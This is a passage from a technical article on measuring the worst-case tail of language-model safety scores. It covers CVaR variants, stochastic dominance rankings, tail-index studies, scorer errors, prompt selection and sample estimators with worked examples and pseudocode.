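Spectral measures, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, replace CVaR's equal weights with weights that can grow towards the worst scores:

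spectral measure = ∫ w(u) Q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where the weights w(u) are never negative, never fall as u rises, and average 1. CVaR is the case in which w is 0 below α and 1/(1 − α) above it. The expected maximum of m independent outputs is also a spectral measure, with w(u) = m·u^(m−1), so averaging maxima amounts to a smooth weighting of the whole distribution. The quantile is not one, because it puts all its weight on a single level and none on the worse levels above it.

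Entropic value-at-risk uses an exponential to emphasise high scores:

entropic value-at-risk = the minimum over θ > 0 of (1/θ) × ln(E[e^(θX)]/(1 − α)).

It is never lower than CVaR at the same α. At α = 0.90 it is about 0.82 for A and 0.39 for B, compared with CVaRs of 0.75 and 0.375. It is mainly useful for computation in large optimisation problems, and is of little use for reporting an evaluation because it can't be described as the average of some set of outputs. A spectral measure is easier to defend, but the evaluator has to justify a curve of weights instead of one tail level.

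### Stochastic dominance

Most of the disagreements so far come from the choice of cutoff or level. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing two conditions at every level.

B is safer than A in the first-order sense if B's quantile is no higher than A's at every level. Neither is safer than the other in this sense, because B's quantile is higher at most levels up to 0.90 and A's is higher above 0.90.

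B is safer than A in the second-order sense if B's CVaR is no higher than A's at every tail level, and this does hold:

| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 0.50 | 0.233 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 0.394 | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.400 |

Finance papers usually define second-order dominance for profits. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) notes that for losses the same comparison is called "increasing convex order", or "stop-loss order" among actuaries.

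When the means are equal, as they are here, second-order dominance implies that one set of scores is a more spread-out version of the other. *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) states that every risk-averse person then prefers the less spread-out set. It adds that, under standard technical conditions, coherent measures which depend only on the distribution of scores must agree with that preference. This explains why, in the opening table, CVaR, the maximum, the expected maximum and the buffered probability can't rank B worse than A, whatever the setting. The quantile can, because it doesn't respect this order, as *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) points out.

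The drawback is that dominance often leaves two conditions unranked. If A's output on prompt 15 had scored 0.05 instead of 0.10, A's mean would fall to 0.1275. A would then be better at α = 0 and worse at α = 0.90, so neither condition would dominate. Evaluators most need help when a model is safer on average but has a few worse outputs, and in that case they still have to decide how much the tail matters.

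### Ranking language models by dominance

Nitsure and colleagues measure how badly dominance fails when it is incomplete. To test whether B dominates A in the first-order sense, they square the difference between the quantiles of A and B at every level and add up the squares. The violation ratio is the share of this total that comes from levels where B is worse. In the 20-prompt example, those levels contribute 0.044 of the total of 0.357, so the ratio is 12%. The second-order ratio uses running totals of the quantiles instead, and in this example it is 0.

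Someone still has to decide how much violation to accept. Nitsure and colleagues tried limits of 8%, 25% and 40%, and the claim that B is safer would fail at 8% but hold at 25% and 40%. They therefore proposed a ranking that needs no limit. It averages each model's violation ratio against all the others and puts the model with the lowest average first.

To tell real differences from chance, they proved a central limit theorem for the second-order ratios, which shows that the sampling error is approximately normal in large samples. They estimated the spread of that error with 1,000 bootstrap resamples and tightened the significance level to allow for the number of pairs compared. The theorem assumes that scores have a smooth density, so it doesn't cover a judge that returns only five values.

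Their main experiment compared 12 models on about 5,000 instructions. Eight automatic metrics scored each answer, and higher scores were better, so the worst cases were in the low tail. They combined the metrics into a "portfolio" by replacing each score with its position among all the models' scores on that metric, then taking a weighted geometric mean of the eight positions. This was the comparison in which Flan-T5 came close to last under dominance but sixth by mean win rate.

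That result is a good argument against win rates, which ignore how badly a model loses. It is weaker support for CVaR in particular, because first-order dominance also put Flan-T5 close to last. The two orders agreed again in a toxicity test of five models, where both ranked MPT-30B safest and Llama 2 70B least safe. Scoring the prompt together with the continuation, instead of the continuation alone, made more difference than the choice of order and moved Falcon 40B from fourth place to second.

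A drawback of the portfolio is that positions keep the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so a disastrous answer and a poor one can end up close together if few answers fall between them. The tail average of a portfolio is therefore an average of relative standing and doesn't measure how much harm the worst answers would do.

### The tail index

CVaR measures how large the worst scores are, whereas the tail index, written ξ, measures how quickly they thin out. To estimate it, analysts pick a high threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed u. Under this distribution, the share of those scores that exceed u by more than y is

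(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0,

where σ sets the scale. Suppose σ = 0.1 and consider scores more than 0.3 above the threshold. They make up 5% of the tail if ξ = 0, 16% if ξ = 0.5, and 0.4% if ξ = −0.25. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which extreme scores keep turning up. A negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit, which in the last case is 0.4 above the threshold.

Doubling every score doubles CVaR and σ but leaves ξ unchanged, so ξ is said to describe a tail's shape rather than its size. Two models could have the same mean and CVaR but different ξ, and the one with the higher ξ would then have worse scores beyond the range of the test. Tail shape also matters in some theoretical work on AI. Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) has heavy-tailed errors, training can raise the scores it gives without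 limit while barely changing the model being trained. That result does not establish whether ξ is useful for comparing models on a benchmark.

### A test of the tail index on four models

Zhou asked whether ξ can separate models that have practically the same mean and the same CVaR at α = 0.90. The study used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, with one continuation for each of 30,000 RealToxicityPrompts per model, scored by Detoxify. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five conditions, or gates, that a pair of models had to meet:

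1. Their means are practically equal.
2. Their CVaRs are practically equal, by an equivalence test.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The generalised Pareto distribution fits both tails, by a standard goodness-of-fit test.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentage points up or down.

A pair that met all five conditions would count as different in shape if the confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. No pair passed, and the conditions ruled out three results that had looked publishable.

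In the 2,000-prompt pilot, the estimates of ξ for Qwen with and without input noise differed by 0.28, but the gap shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. The goodness-of-fit test had not rejected the pilot's fits, so passing it does not guarantee a reliable estimate. The pilot's wide intervals were a better warning, running from 0.24 to 1.00 without noise and from 0.65 to 1.33 with it. By Zhou's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 tail scores per model, or 31,400 prompts at α = 0.95. A gap of 0.05 requires about 125,600 prompts. These figures assume that ξ is near 0. At values near 0.9, as in the pilot, about 3.6 times as many prompts are needed.

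The scale of the scores also produced misleading estimates. Detoxify scores can't exceed 1, so they can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Yet on the raw scores, ξ was between 0.91 and 1.21 for all four models at the 95th percentile, which would mean very heavy tails. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the fit for three of the four models. At the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's estimate fell to −1.01 because so many of its worst scores were crowded just below 1. Zhou then replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the crowded end of the scale. At the 99th percentile, the new estimates were between −0.18 and 0.00, so the tails were light, and the fit was acceptable for all four models.

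This crowding is a problem for CVaR too. Zhou prints three Mistral-Nemo outputs that scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a fictional death threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument on a bus. A reader would probably not call them equally harmful, but they count almost equally in any average of Detoxify scores.

The last false lead appeared when Zhou compared all six pairs at five thresholds, the 95th through 99th percentiles. At the 97th, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 with intervals that did not overlap, and they met every condition except stability. No pair passed at the other four thresholds. Qwen's estimate varied by much more than this difference as the threshold changed. Someone who had looked only at the 97th percentile could have reported the difference without knowing it was unstable.

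The negative result depends on one of the six pairs in the final comparison, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, because only that pair had practically equal means and CVaRs. Its gap was 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. In simulations with a true gap of exactly 0.10, the pass rule was met only about 46% of the time, even with large samples. Zhou concludes only that no effect of at least 0.10 was detected on one pair, not that none exists. The study also covers a single dataset and includes no case in which the protocol accepted a real difference between language models. A second scorer, based on how improbable each continuation was under another model, didn't help because the generalised Pareto distribution fitted none of its tails.

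Zhou also chose the final threshold, the 99th percentile, after seeing the data. Zhou treats this as a matter of presentation, since no pair passed at any threshold, but the choice weakens the final comparison. The worst 1% of 30,000 scores is 300 scores, fewer than the 500 that the protocol requires. With 300 per model, the 95% margin of error on a gap in ξ is about 0.15 by the study's formula, so a true gap of 0.10 would usually be missed. The stability check also can't be completed at this threshold, because there is no threshold two percentage points above the 99th percentile.

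The study is therefore stronger evidence that ξ is hard to estimate than that models don't differ in it. The practical advice is much the same either way, because an evaluation with a few thousand prompts can't measure ξ well enough to compare models. Zhou concludes that the approach of Nitsure and colleagues, which never estimates a tail's shape, is the appropriate one where ξ adds nothing to CVaR.

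## Which scores the tail is drawn from

An evaluator can compute CVaR from several lists of scores, and the results can differ greatly for the same model. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one prompt can produce a harmless reply on the first attempt and a toxic one on the second. The evaluator has to decide how to treat repeated attempts, whether to trust the scorer, which scale to use and which prompts to include.

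### Four tails

Suppose a model has answered every prompt several times. "The worst 5%" could then refer to any of these:

- Single generations: the evaluator keeps one output per prompt and takes the worst 5% of those.
- Pooled generations: every output for every prompt goes into one list.
- Prompt averages: each prompt gets the average score of its outputs, and the tail holds the prompts with the highest averages.
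- Worst generations: each prompt gets the score of its worst output, and the tail holds the prompts with the highest of these.

Published work draws the tail from more than one kind of score. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with a single response to each. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt, which is the average of pass/fail scores for that prompt. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) filters a model's replies and records the highest toxicity among those that pass, so its CVaR is calculated from the scores of the worst generations.

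Two invented models show how far apart the results can be. Both fail on 2% of outputs, and a failure scores 1 while anything else scores 0. Model C has a 2% chance of failing on every prompt. Model D always fails on 2% of prompts and never fails on the others. With a very large number of prompts, CVaR at α = 0.95 is:

| Scores in the list | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Single generations | 0.40 | 0.40 |
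| Pooled generations | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Long-run prompt averages | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Worst of 50 generations | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Single and pooled generations have the same population CVaR when each prompt contributes the same number of outputs. Pooling only makes the estimate more precise, and by less than the number of outputs suggests, because outputs for the same prompt tend to be similar. C's prompts are all equally prone to failure, so C looks almost harmless when each prompt is scored by its average, but very bad when scored by the worst of 50 generations, because 64% of its prompts produce at least one failure.

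Which scores to use depends on who might be harmed and how. Single or pooled generations describe the replies users get when each asks once. Prompt averages show which prompts a model consistently handles badly, which helps a developer decide what to fix. Worst generations are suitable when an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this kind of score for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed.

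All four lists are the same under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next word, because every attempt then gives the same output. Angell and colleagues used greedy decoding for their single answers but random sampling for the 10,000 answers per request. The sharp rise they found in requests with a harmful answer therefore reflects both the switch to random sampling and the extra attempts.

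### Why averaging first lowers CVaR

Averaging a prompt's outputs before computing CVaR can never raise the population value. The proof uses the minimum formula. Let X be the score of a random output for a random prompt, and let M be the average score for that prompt. The excess (X − q)⁺ is a convex function of X, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, so the excess of an average is at most the average of the excesses:

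(M − q)⁺ ≤ E[(X − q)⁺, given the prompt].

Averaging both sides over all prompts gives E[(M − q)⁺] ≤ E[(X − q)⁺]. The expression q + E[(· − q)⁺]/(1 − α) is therefore no larger for M than for X at every q. CVaR is the minimum of this expression over q, so the CVaR of M is no larger than the CVaR of X. The same argument works for the average of any fixed number of outputs.

To see how large the drop can be, suppose the prompts' true means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs for each prompt vary normally around its mean, also with variance 1. The worst 5% of a standard normal distribution average 2.063, and CVaR is that number times the standard deviation:

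| Scores in the list | Variance | CVaR at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Single generations | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2.92 |
| Averages of five generations | 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 | 2.26 |
| True prompt means | 1 | 2.06 |

Scoring each prompt by the worst of its five generations gives a CVaR of about 3.7. So an evaluator who writes only that "CVaR at 0.95 was 2.3, from five outputs per prompt" has left out an essential detail, namely which scores the tail was drawn from.

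Averages of five outputs per prompt also overstate the CVaR of the true prompt means, because some randomness remains after averaging. With 20 outputs per prompt, the CVaR would be 2.11, close to the 2.06 for the true means. The CVaR of each prompt's worst output, by contrast, keeps rising as the number of outputs grows.

Evaluation scores vary both between questions and between repeated answers to the same question, in proportions that differ from task to task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of variation. *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency NIST, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others.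 On questions about whether arguments are logically valid, difficulty varied less and the models were less consistent. Averaging repeated answers to each question would therefore change the tail more on the logic task.

### Scorer errors collect in the tail

Even a fairly accurate scorer can badly distort CVaR. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are toxic and deserve a score of 0.9, while the other 990 deserve 0.05. The scorer gets all of these right except for 20 harmless outputs, to which it gives 0.9. At α = 0.95 the tail holds 50 outputs:

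| | Outputs at 0.9 in the tail | Outputs at 0.05 in the tail | CVaR | Mean of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 10 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.059 |
| Measured scores | 30 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.076 |

The scorer is wrong about only 2% of harmless outputs, but two-thirds of its high scores are false alarms. These false alarms raise the mean by 0.017 and CVaR by 20 times as much, 0.34, because CVaR divides the same total error by 50 outputs instead of 1,000.

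As models get safer, false alarms make up a larger share of the measured CVaR. If a new version wrote one toxic output per 1,000 and the scorer still raised 20 false alarms, the true CVaR would fall from 0.22 to 0.07. The measured CVaR would fall only from 0.56 to 0.41, and most of that 0.41 would come from the false alarms.

Random errors have a similar effect. Even if a scorer's errors average zero for every output, the measured CVaR can't be lower than the true one in the population, because upward errors move some outputs into the tail and downward errors move others out. This follows from the inequality for averages, with the true score in place of the prompt average and the measured score in place of the single generation.

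Systematic misses can instead make the tail look too mild. Surana and colleagues note that Perspective is known to give false alarms on African American English and may fail to detect implicit toxicity, such as a stereotype presented as a fact. When they tested a method that steers GPT-2 away from toxic words, no output scored above 0.5 on RealToxicityPrompts, but 1.5% did on ToxiGen, a collection of prejudiced statements written to avoid slurs. Because Perspective may miss this kind of text, the true failure rate on ToxiGen may be higher than 1.5%. They write that an ideal evaluation would add other classifiers and human annotators.

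Language-model judges don't all measure the same thing. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), some are told to consider only whether a text is unsafe, while more recent ones also consider whether it is relevant and useful to the person asking. A hateful but useless reply could therefore rank among the most harmful outputs under the first kind of judge and much lower under the second. The two tails would then contain different outputs, and readers couldn't tell this from the CVaRs alone.

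Abhishek and colleagues combine the scores of three judges using a formula weighted towards the most severe score. If two judges give 0.1 and the third gives 0.9, the combined score is 0.69, whereas the plain average is 0.37. This makes harmful responses less likely to be missed, but a single mistaken judge can put a harmless response into the tail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a judge and the model with the lowest CVaR. The judges didn't know which model had written each response, but a judge might still favour text that resembles its own.

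Some studies described as having human labels don't contain any. Chen and colleagues compare a "machine" toxicity score with a "human" one, but the "human" score comes from Detoxify, and the "machine" score comes from a version of Detoxify that they retrained on a deliberately skewed set of comments. This is a reasonable, inexpensive way to test a control method, but it can't show how the method would perform against real people's judgement.

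The best remedy is for people to reread the outputs in the tail and correct their scores. For 1,000 outputs at α = 0.95, they start with the 50 highest-scoring outputs. If a corrected score drops below the scores of outputs just outside the tail, those outputs may now belong in it, so the readers continue down the list until 50 corrected scores are at least as high as the next unread output's score. In the example, this brings CVaR back to 0.22.

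Rereading the highest-scoring outputs first finds false alarms but not toxic outputs that scored low, so the corrected figure may be too low. Reading a random sample of low-scoring outputs is a partial check. If five toxic outputs were hidden among 970 low scores, checking 100 at random would give a 42% chance of finding at least one. When comparing two conditions, readers should check both tails by the same rule, since correcting only the worse-looking condition would favour it, and they should not know which condition produced each output.

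### The scale of the score

Correct labels still leave a choice of scale. Squaring the scores can reverse a CVaR ranking, as an earlier example showed, and so can a transformation that evaluators actually use, −log(1 − h), where h is a harm score between 0 and 1. Suppose the two worst outputs of one model score 0.99 and 0.50, and those of another both score 0.80:

| Worst two scores | CVaR of h | CVaR of −log(1 − h) |
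|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.745 | 2.65 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.800 | 1.61 |

The second model is worse on the original scale but better on the logarithmic one, whereas a quantile would rank the two models the same way on both scales.

Abhishek and colleagues' results contain a reversal of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher CVaR than Qwen3-235B on the 0–1 scale (0.971 against 0.967) but a lower one on the logarithmic scale they prefer (3.868 against 3.895). Both gaps are so small that the two models are probably indistinguishable, but the example shows that the problem can occur in real results.

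They prefer the logarithmic scale because scores on the 0–1 scale saturate, meaning that they crowd just below the maximum. On the 0–1 scale, 10 of their 11 models have CVaRs between 0.962 and 0.998. This is partly because they combine four kinds of harm by multiplying the four values of 1 − h and subtracting the product from 1. A response that scores a moderate 0.5 on all four gets a combined score of 0.94, which leaves little room for worse responses to score higher.

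Taking logarithms spreads these scores out, but averaging on that scale assumes that the step from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much harm as the step from 0 to 0.9. That is a strong assumption, because a classifier's third decimal place probably doesn't carry that much information. Abhishek and colleagues say that their scores are meaningful only as an ordering, and an ordering doesn't determine which scale to average on.

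Saturation can also come from very hard prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, test ways of keeping a model safe when half of its new training examples are harmful. They give each model 700 harmful prompts and use a classifier to score one response per prompt. For Qwen-3.5-4B trained to classify sentiment, their method lowered the median score from 0.446 to 0.272, but the 99th percentile only from 0.992 to 0.947. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report medians in their main results because the higher quantiles were close to 1 under every method. A CVaR at α = 0.99 would also have been close to 1, so it would have barely distinguished the methods. With prompts this difficult, a lower tail level or the share of responses above a cutoff gives a clearer comparison.

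When judges grade from 1 to 5, CVaR at α = 0.95 stops rising once 5% of outputs get the top grade, as it does with pass/fail scores. CVaR also treats the steps between grades as equal, which is doubtful if a 5 means instructions for a weapon and a 2 means a rude remark. Evaluators who use such scales should report how many outputs in the tail got each grade. "Ten 5s and forty 4s" is more informative than "CVaR = 4.2", and it lets readers apply their own weights.

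### Which population the prompts represent

CVaR describes the worst few per cent of a particular set of prompts, and benchmark prompts often don't resemble those of any user. OpenAI built the main safety tests in its GPT-6 Astra system card around conversations that its existing models were handling poorly, and it states that the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. Abhishek and colleagues likewise say that SHARP doesn't estimate real-world rates of harm.

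The mix of prompts can change CVaR greatly. Suppose 1% of real prompts are adversarial, and the model gives a reply scoring 0.9 to a fifth of those and a reply scoring 0.05 to everything else. On a benchmark made up entirely of adversarial prompts, CVaR at α = 0.95 is 0.90. In real use, only 0.2% of replies score 0.9, and CVaR is 0.084. A benchmark with no adversarial prompts would give 0.05 and miss the 0.9 replies. An evaluator who knows the mix of real traffic can correct for this by weighting prompts so that each type has the same share of the total weight as it has in real traffic, then averaging the worst scores that make up 5% of that weight, though any error in the estimated mix carries over to the result.

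Hard prompts are still useful for finding failures, and they can be the right population when the concern is a determined attacker. But choosing prompts because an older model failed on them biases comparisons with a newer one. In the normal example above, the worst 5% of single generations averaged 2.92. Running the same model on those prompts again would give an average of only 1.46, because half of the variation was luck. A new model identical to the old one would therefore seem to have halved the average score on these prompts. OpenAI acknowledges a related effect in its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The attacks were designed to work on earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse on them than GPT-6 Astra.

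Developers with access to real traffic can test on that instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* attributes to OpenAI, tests a model on real, anonymised user conversations before release. Its estimates of how often the model would misbehave were better than those from challenging prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, it predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Its advantage over challenging prompts came from the large changes, as it beat them in only two of the five categories that changed less. These results concern how often failures happen, so they are only indirect evidence about CVaR, which also depends on how bad the failures are.

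### Whether a fixed benchmark has sampling error

Some evaluators argue that a fixed benchmark has no prompt-sampling error, because the model answered every prompt and nobody drew the prompts at random from a larger set. On this view, only the model's outputs vary by chance. With greedy decoding they don't vary either, so scorer mistakes are the only source of error left in the CVaR.

The argument is correct about one quantity, which Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy: performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark. They distinguish it from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST notes that the usual interval, based on the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.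 The same distinction applies to CVaR.

Someone who reads that a model's worst outputs are mild usually wants to know about prompts that nobody has tested yet, so the choice of prompts is a source of error. Wording alone can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing out harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewrite. A benchmark with only the original wording would have recorded that request as safe.

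Repeating the same prompts doesn't solve this, because more generations reduce only the randomness within prompts. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark in two levels, with prompts that vary in difficulty and several generations for each. In its example with normal distributions, the variance of the overall mean with n prompts and k generations per prompt is (1 + 1/k)/n, so even unlimited generations would only halve the variance compared with one generation per prompt.

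The fixed-benchmark view suits a developer who runs the same safety suite on every model version and asks whether the latest version did worse on that suite. A claim about similar but untested prompts needs the wider interval.

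## Computing the tail average from a sample

Two programs can return different CVaRs for the same list of scores because their formulas treat the score at the edge of the tail differently. For condition A at α = 0.90, one common formula gives 0.567 and the others give 0.75. The difference is largest when the tail is small or many scores are tied.

Sort the n scores and let k = n(1 − α) be the tail count, the number of scores that the tail should hold. The sample quantile is the score at position nα in ascending order, with nα rounded up if it isn't whole. There are five common ways to estimate CVaR:

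- At or above: the mean of all scores at or above the sample quantile.
- Strictly above: the mean of all scores above the sample quantile.
- Top k: the mean of the k highest scores, with k rounded down.
- Weighted: the sum of the highest scores, with the last one counted fractionally if k isn't whole, divided by k.
- Minimum formula: the smallest value, over all q, of q + (1/k) × the sum of (x − q)⁺ over the sample.

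For condition A they give:

| Estimator | α = 0.90 (k = 2) | α = 0.925 (k = 1.5) | α = 0.95 (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above | 0.567 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Strictly above | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top k | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Minimum formula | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

At α = 0.90 the sample quantile is the 18th score, 0.20. Averaging all scores at or above it uses three scores, although the worst 10% of 20 scores is only two. When k is whole and no scores tie, this formula always includes one score too many, which lowers the result by (CVaR − quantile)/(k + 1). For condition A the reduction is 0.55/3, or 0.18. With 1,000 prompts, α = 0.95 and the same CVaR − quantile of 0.55, it would be 0.55/51, or 0.01.

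At α = 0.925, the tail should hold one and a half scores. The weighted estimator counts 0.90 in full and 0.60 at half weight, so it gives (0.90 + 0.30)/1.5 = 0.80. Rounding the number of scores down to one gives the average of the worst 5%, and rounding it up to two gives the average of the worst 10%, but the evaluator asked for the worst 7.5%.

### Why the minimum formula gives the weighted average

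Rockafellar and Uryasev extended CVaR to discrete distributions in 2002, partly because finite samples produce such distributions. A sample of 20 scores is a discrete distribution with probability 1/20 on each score, so their formula applies to it directly.

Put the sample quantile in for q, and suppose that m scores lie above it. The sum of their excesses is the sum of those m scores minus mq. Adding q and collecting terms gives

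CVaR = (sum of the m scores above q + (k − m) × q)/k.

The quantile therefore gets the remaining weight, k − m. At α = 0.925, m is 1 and k − m is 0.5, as in the calculation above.

*Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (Zwingmann and Holzmann, 2016) derives the same estimator for the lower tail and compares it with a cruder one that divides the sum of the tail scores by k without adjusting the last score. For condition A at α = 0.925, the cruder version gives (0.60 + 0.90)/1.5 = 1.00, which is higher than any score in the sample. The paper proves that the two versions differ by at most the boundary score divided by k, so the error disappears as the sample grows, but adjusting the last score avoids it altogether.

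Jurečková and colleagues derive the mean of the top k scores, with k rounded down, but in their printed formula the sum mistakenly starts at position k from the bottom of the sorted list. The formula as printed gives 1.295 for condition A at α = 0.90, which is impossible because scores can't exceed 1.

The weighted estimator takes only a few lines:

```
sort the scores x from highest to lowest
k = n * (1 - alpha)
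m = k rounded down
total = sum of the first m scores
if k > m:
    total = total + (k - m) * x[m + 1]
CVaR = total / k
```

The weighted program also tolerates rounding errors. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 20 × (1 − 0.9) comes out as 1.9999999999999996. A "top k" program that rounds this down keeps only one score and returns 0.90 instead of 0.75. The weighted program also sets m to 1, but gives the second score a weight of almost exactly 1, so it still returns 0.75.

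### Quantile definitions and software defaults

Many evaluators compute a quantile with a library function and then average the scores beyond it, so the result depends on how the library defines a quantile. Hyndman and Fan (1996) catalogued nine definitions used in statistical packages. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017) explains that three of these return an observed score or the average of two, while six interpolate between neighbouring scores. For condition A at α = 0.90, the nine definitions give values from 0.20 to 0.56.

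The sample quantile used above is type 1 in this catalogue. According to SAS (2021), its software uses type 2 by default, while R, Julia, SciPy and NumPy use type 7. For condition A at α = 0.90, type 2 gives 0.40, halfway between the 18th and 19th scores, and type 7 gives 0.24, a tenth of the way between them. Both values are above the 18th score, 0.20, so averaging the scores at or above either one gives 0.75. An evaluator who follows a published formula exactly can therefore get 0.567 where NumPy's default gives 0.75.

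Type 7 always selects exactly k scores when k is whole and no scores tie. When k isn't whole, it usually rounds k up, so at α = 0.925 it gives 0.75 instead of 0.80. It is popular more for historical reasons than theoretical ones. According to the R Project's documentation, Hyndman and Fan recommended type 8, but type 7 was already the default in early versions of R and in S, R's predecessor.

According to SAS, the nine quantile definitions tend to agree for samples of 100 or more and differ most in small samples with wide gaps between scores. But the highest toxicity scores can be far apart even in a large sample, so the definitions can still disagree there. With 200 prompts and α = 0.99, for example, the quantile falls between the second and third highest scores.

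There is a simple way to keep a library's quantile function without depending on its definition. Instead of averaging the scores beyond the quantile q, compute

q + (mean of (x − q)⁺ over all n scores)/(1 − α).

If k is a whole number, all nine quantile definitions give a q between the two scores on either side of the tail's edge, and the expression has the same value everywhere in that range. If k isn't a whole number, only the boundary score gives the exact minimum, so the quantile should be type 1.

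### Ties in graded scores

Changing the quantile definition doesn't help when many scores tie at the edge of the tail. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs from 1 to 5 and gives a 4 to 130 of them. At α = 0.95 the tail holds 50 outputs, and the estimates depend on the number of 5s as follows:

| Outputs graded 5 | At or above | Strictly above | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.01 | 5.00 | 4.02 |
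| 20 | 4.13 | 5.00 | 4.40 |
| 49 | 4.27 | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| 60 | 5.00 | no scores | 5.00 |

The average of the grades strictly above the quantile is the same for one 5 as for 49, and it is undefined when there are 60, because no grade is higher than the quantile. The average of the grades at or above the quantile barely rises between one 5 and 49, because it includes all 130 of the 4s. It then jumps from 4.28 to 5.00 when the number of 5s goes from 50 to 51. Only the weighted estimator rises steadily, by 0.02 for each 4 in the tail replaced by a 5.

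The mean of the top 50 scores gives the same result as the weighted estimator here. Sorting puts some of the 4s inside the tail and others outside, but which ones it includes doesn't affect the mean, since their values are equal. It does affect which outputs someone reading the tail will see. The software may pick the same tied outputs every time, so it is better to choose among them at random.

Bootstrap resampling draws some scores more than once, so it creates ties even when all the original scores differ. Suppose a resample from condition A contains the 0.90 once and the 0.60 three times. At α = 0.90, its two highest scores average 0.75, but averaging the scores "at or above" the quantile gives 0.675 and averaging those "strictly above" it gives 0.90, under any of the nine quantile definitions. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates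 of the CVaR*, describe a bootstrap that recomputes the "at or above" average in each resample. They consider only continuous outcomes, so ties in the original data aren't a problem, but their resamples still contain ties.

### Smoothing the edge of the tail

All of these estimators have a sharp edge. A score just inside the tail counts in full and one just outside doesn't count at all, apart from the one score that the weighted estimator may split. Scaillet (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis of Expected Shortfall*, proposed replacing this edge with a gradual one, using a method known as kernel smoothing. For the upper tail, the estimator is

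smoothed CVaR = (1/k) × the sum of x × A((x − q)/h) over all scores x.

The function A rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so scores well above q get weights near 1 and scores well below it get weights near 0. The bandwidth h sets how gradual the rise is, and q is the value that makes the weights add up to k.

With a normal kernel and h = 0.1, condition A has q = 0.41 at α = 0.90. The score of 0.90 gets a weight of 1.00, the score of 0.60 gets 0.97 and the score of 0.20 gets 0.02. The smoothed CVaR is 0.744, close to the unsmoothed value of 0.75.

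Chen (2008), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Expected Shortfall*, compared the smoothed estimator with the plain tail average and found that smoothing did not improve accuracy. This was surprising because smoothing does reduce the error of an estimated quantile. Chen recommended the plain average.

A likely reason is that a quantile depends on only one or two scores, so it benefits from information about their neighbours, whereas a tail average already combines k scores. The position of the tail's edge also has little effect on the average, because the minimum formula is nearly flat around its lowest point. In a related result, Zwingmann and Holzmann prove that for some distributions where the sample quantile converges slowly or has a lopsided error, the tail average still has an approximately normal error that shrinks at the usual rate.

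Another simulation tested smoothing on a distribution whose density jumps at the quantile. It drew 5,000 samples of 100 observations each and estimated the average of the lowest fifth, which was −0.5 in the population. On average, the plain estimator was too high by 0.011 and the smoothed one by 0.019. Their standard deviations were almost the same, 0.110 and 0.112.

The smoothed estimate for the upper tail also can't exceed the weighted estimate, which already tends to be slightly low in small samples. The smoothing weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k, and no such weights can give a higher total than putting full weight on the highest scores.

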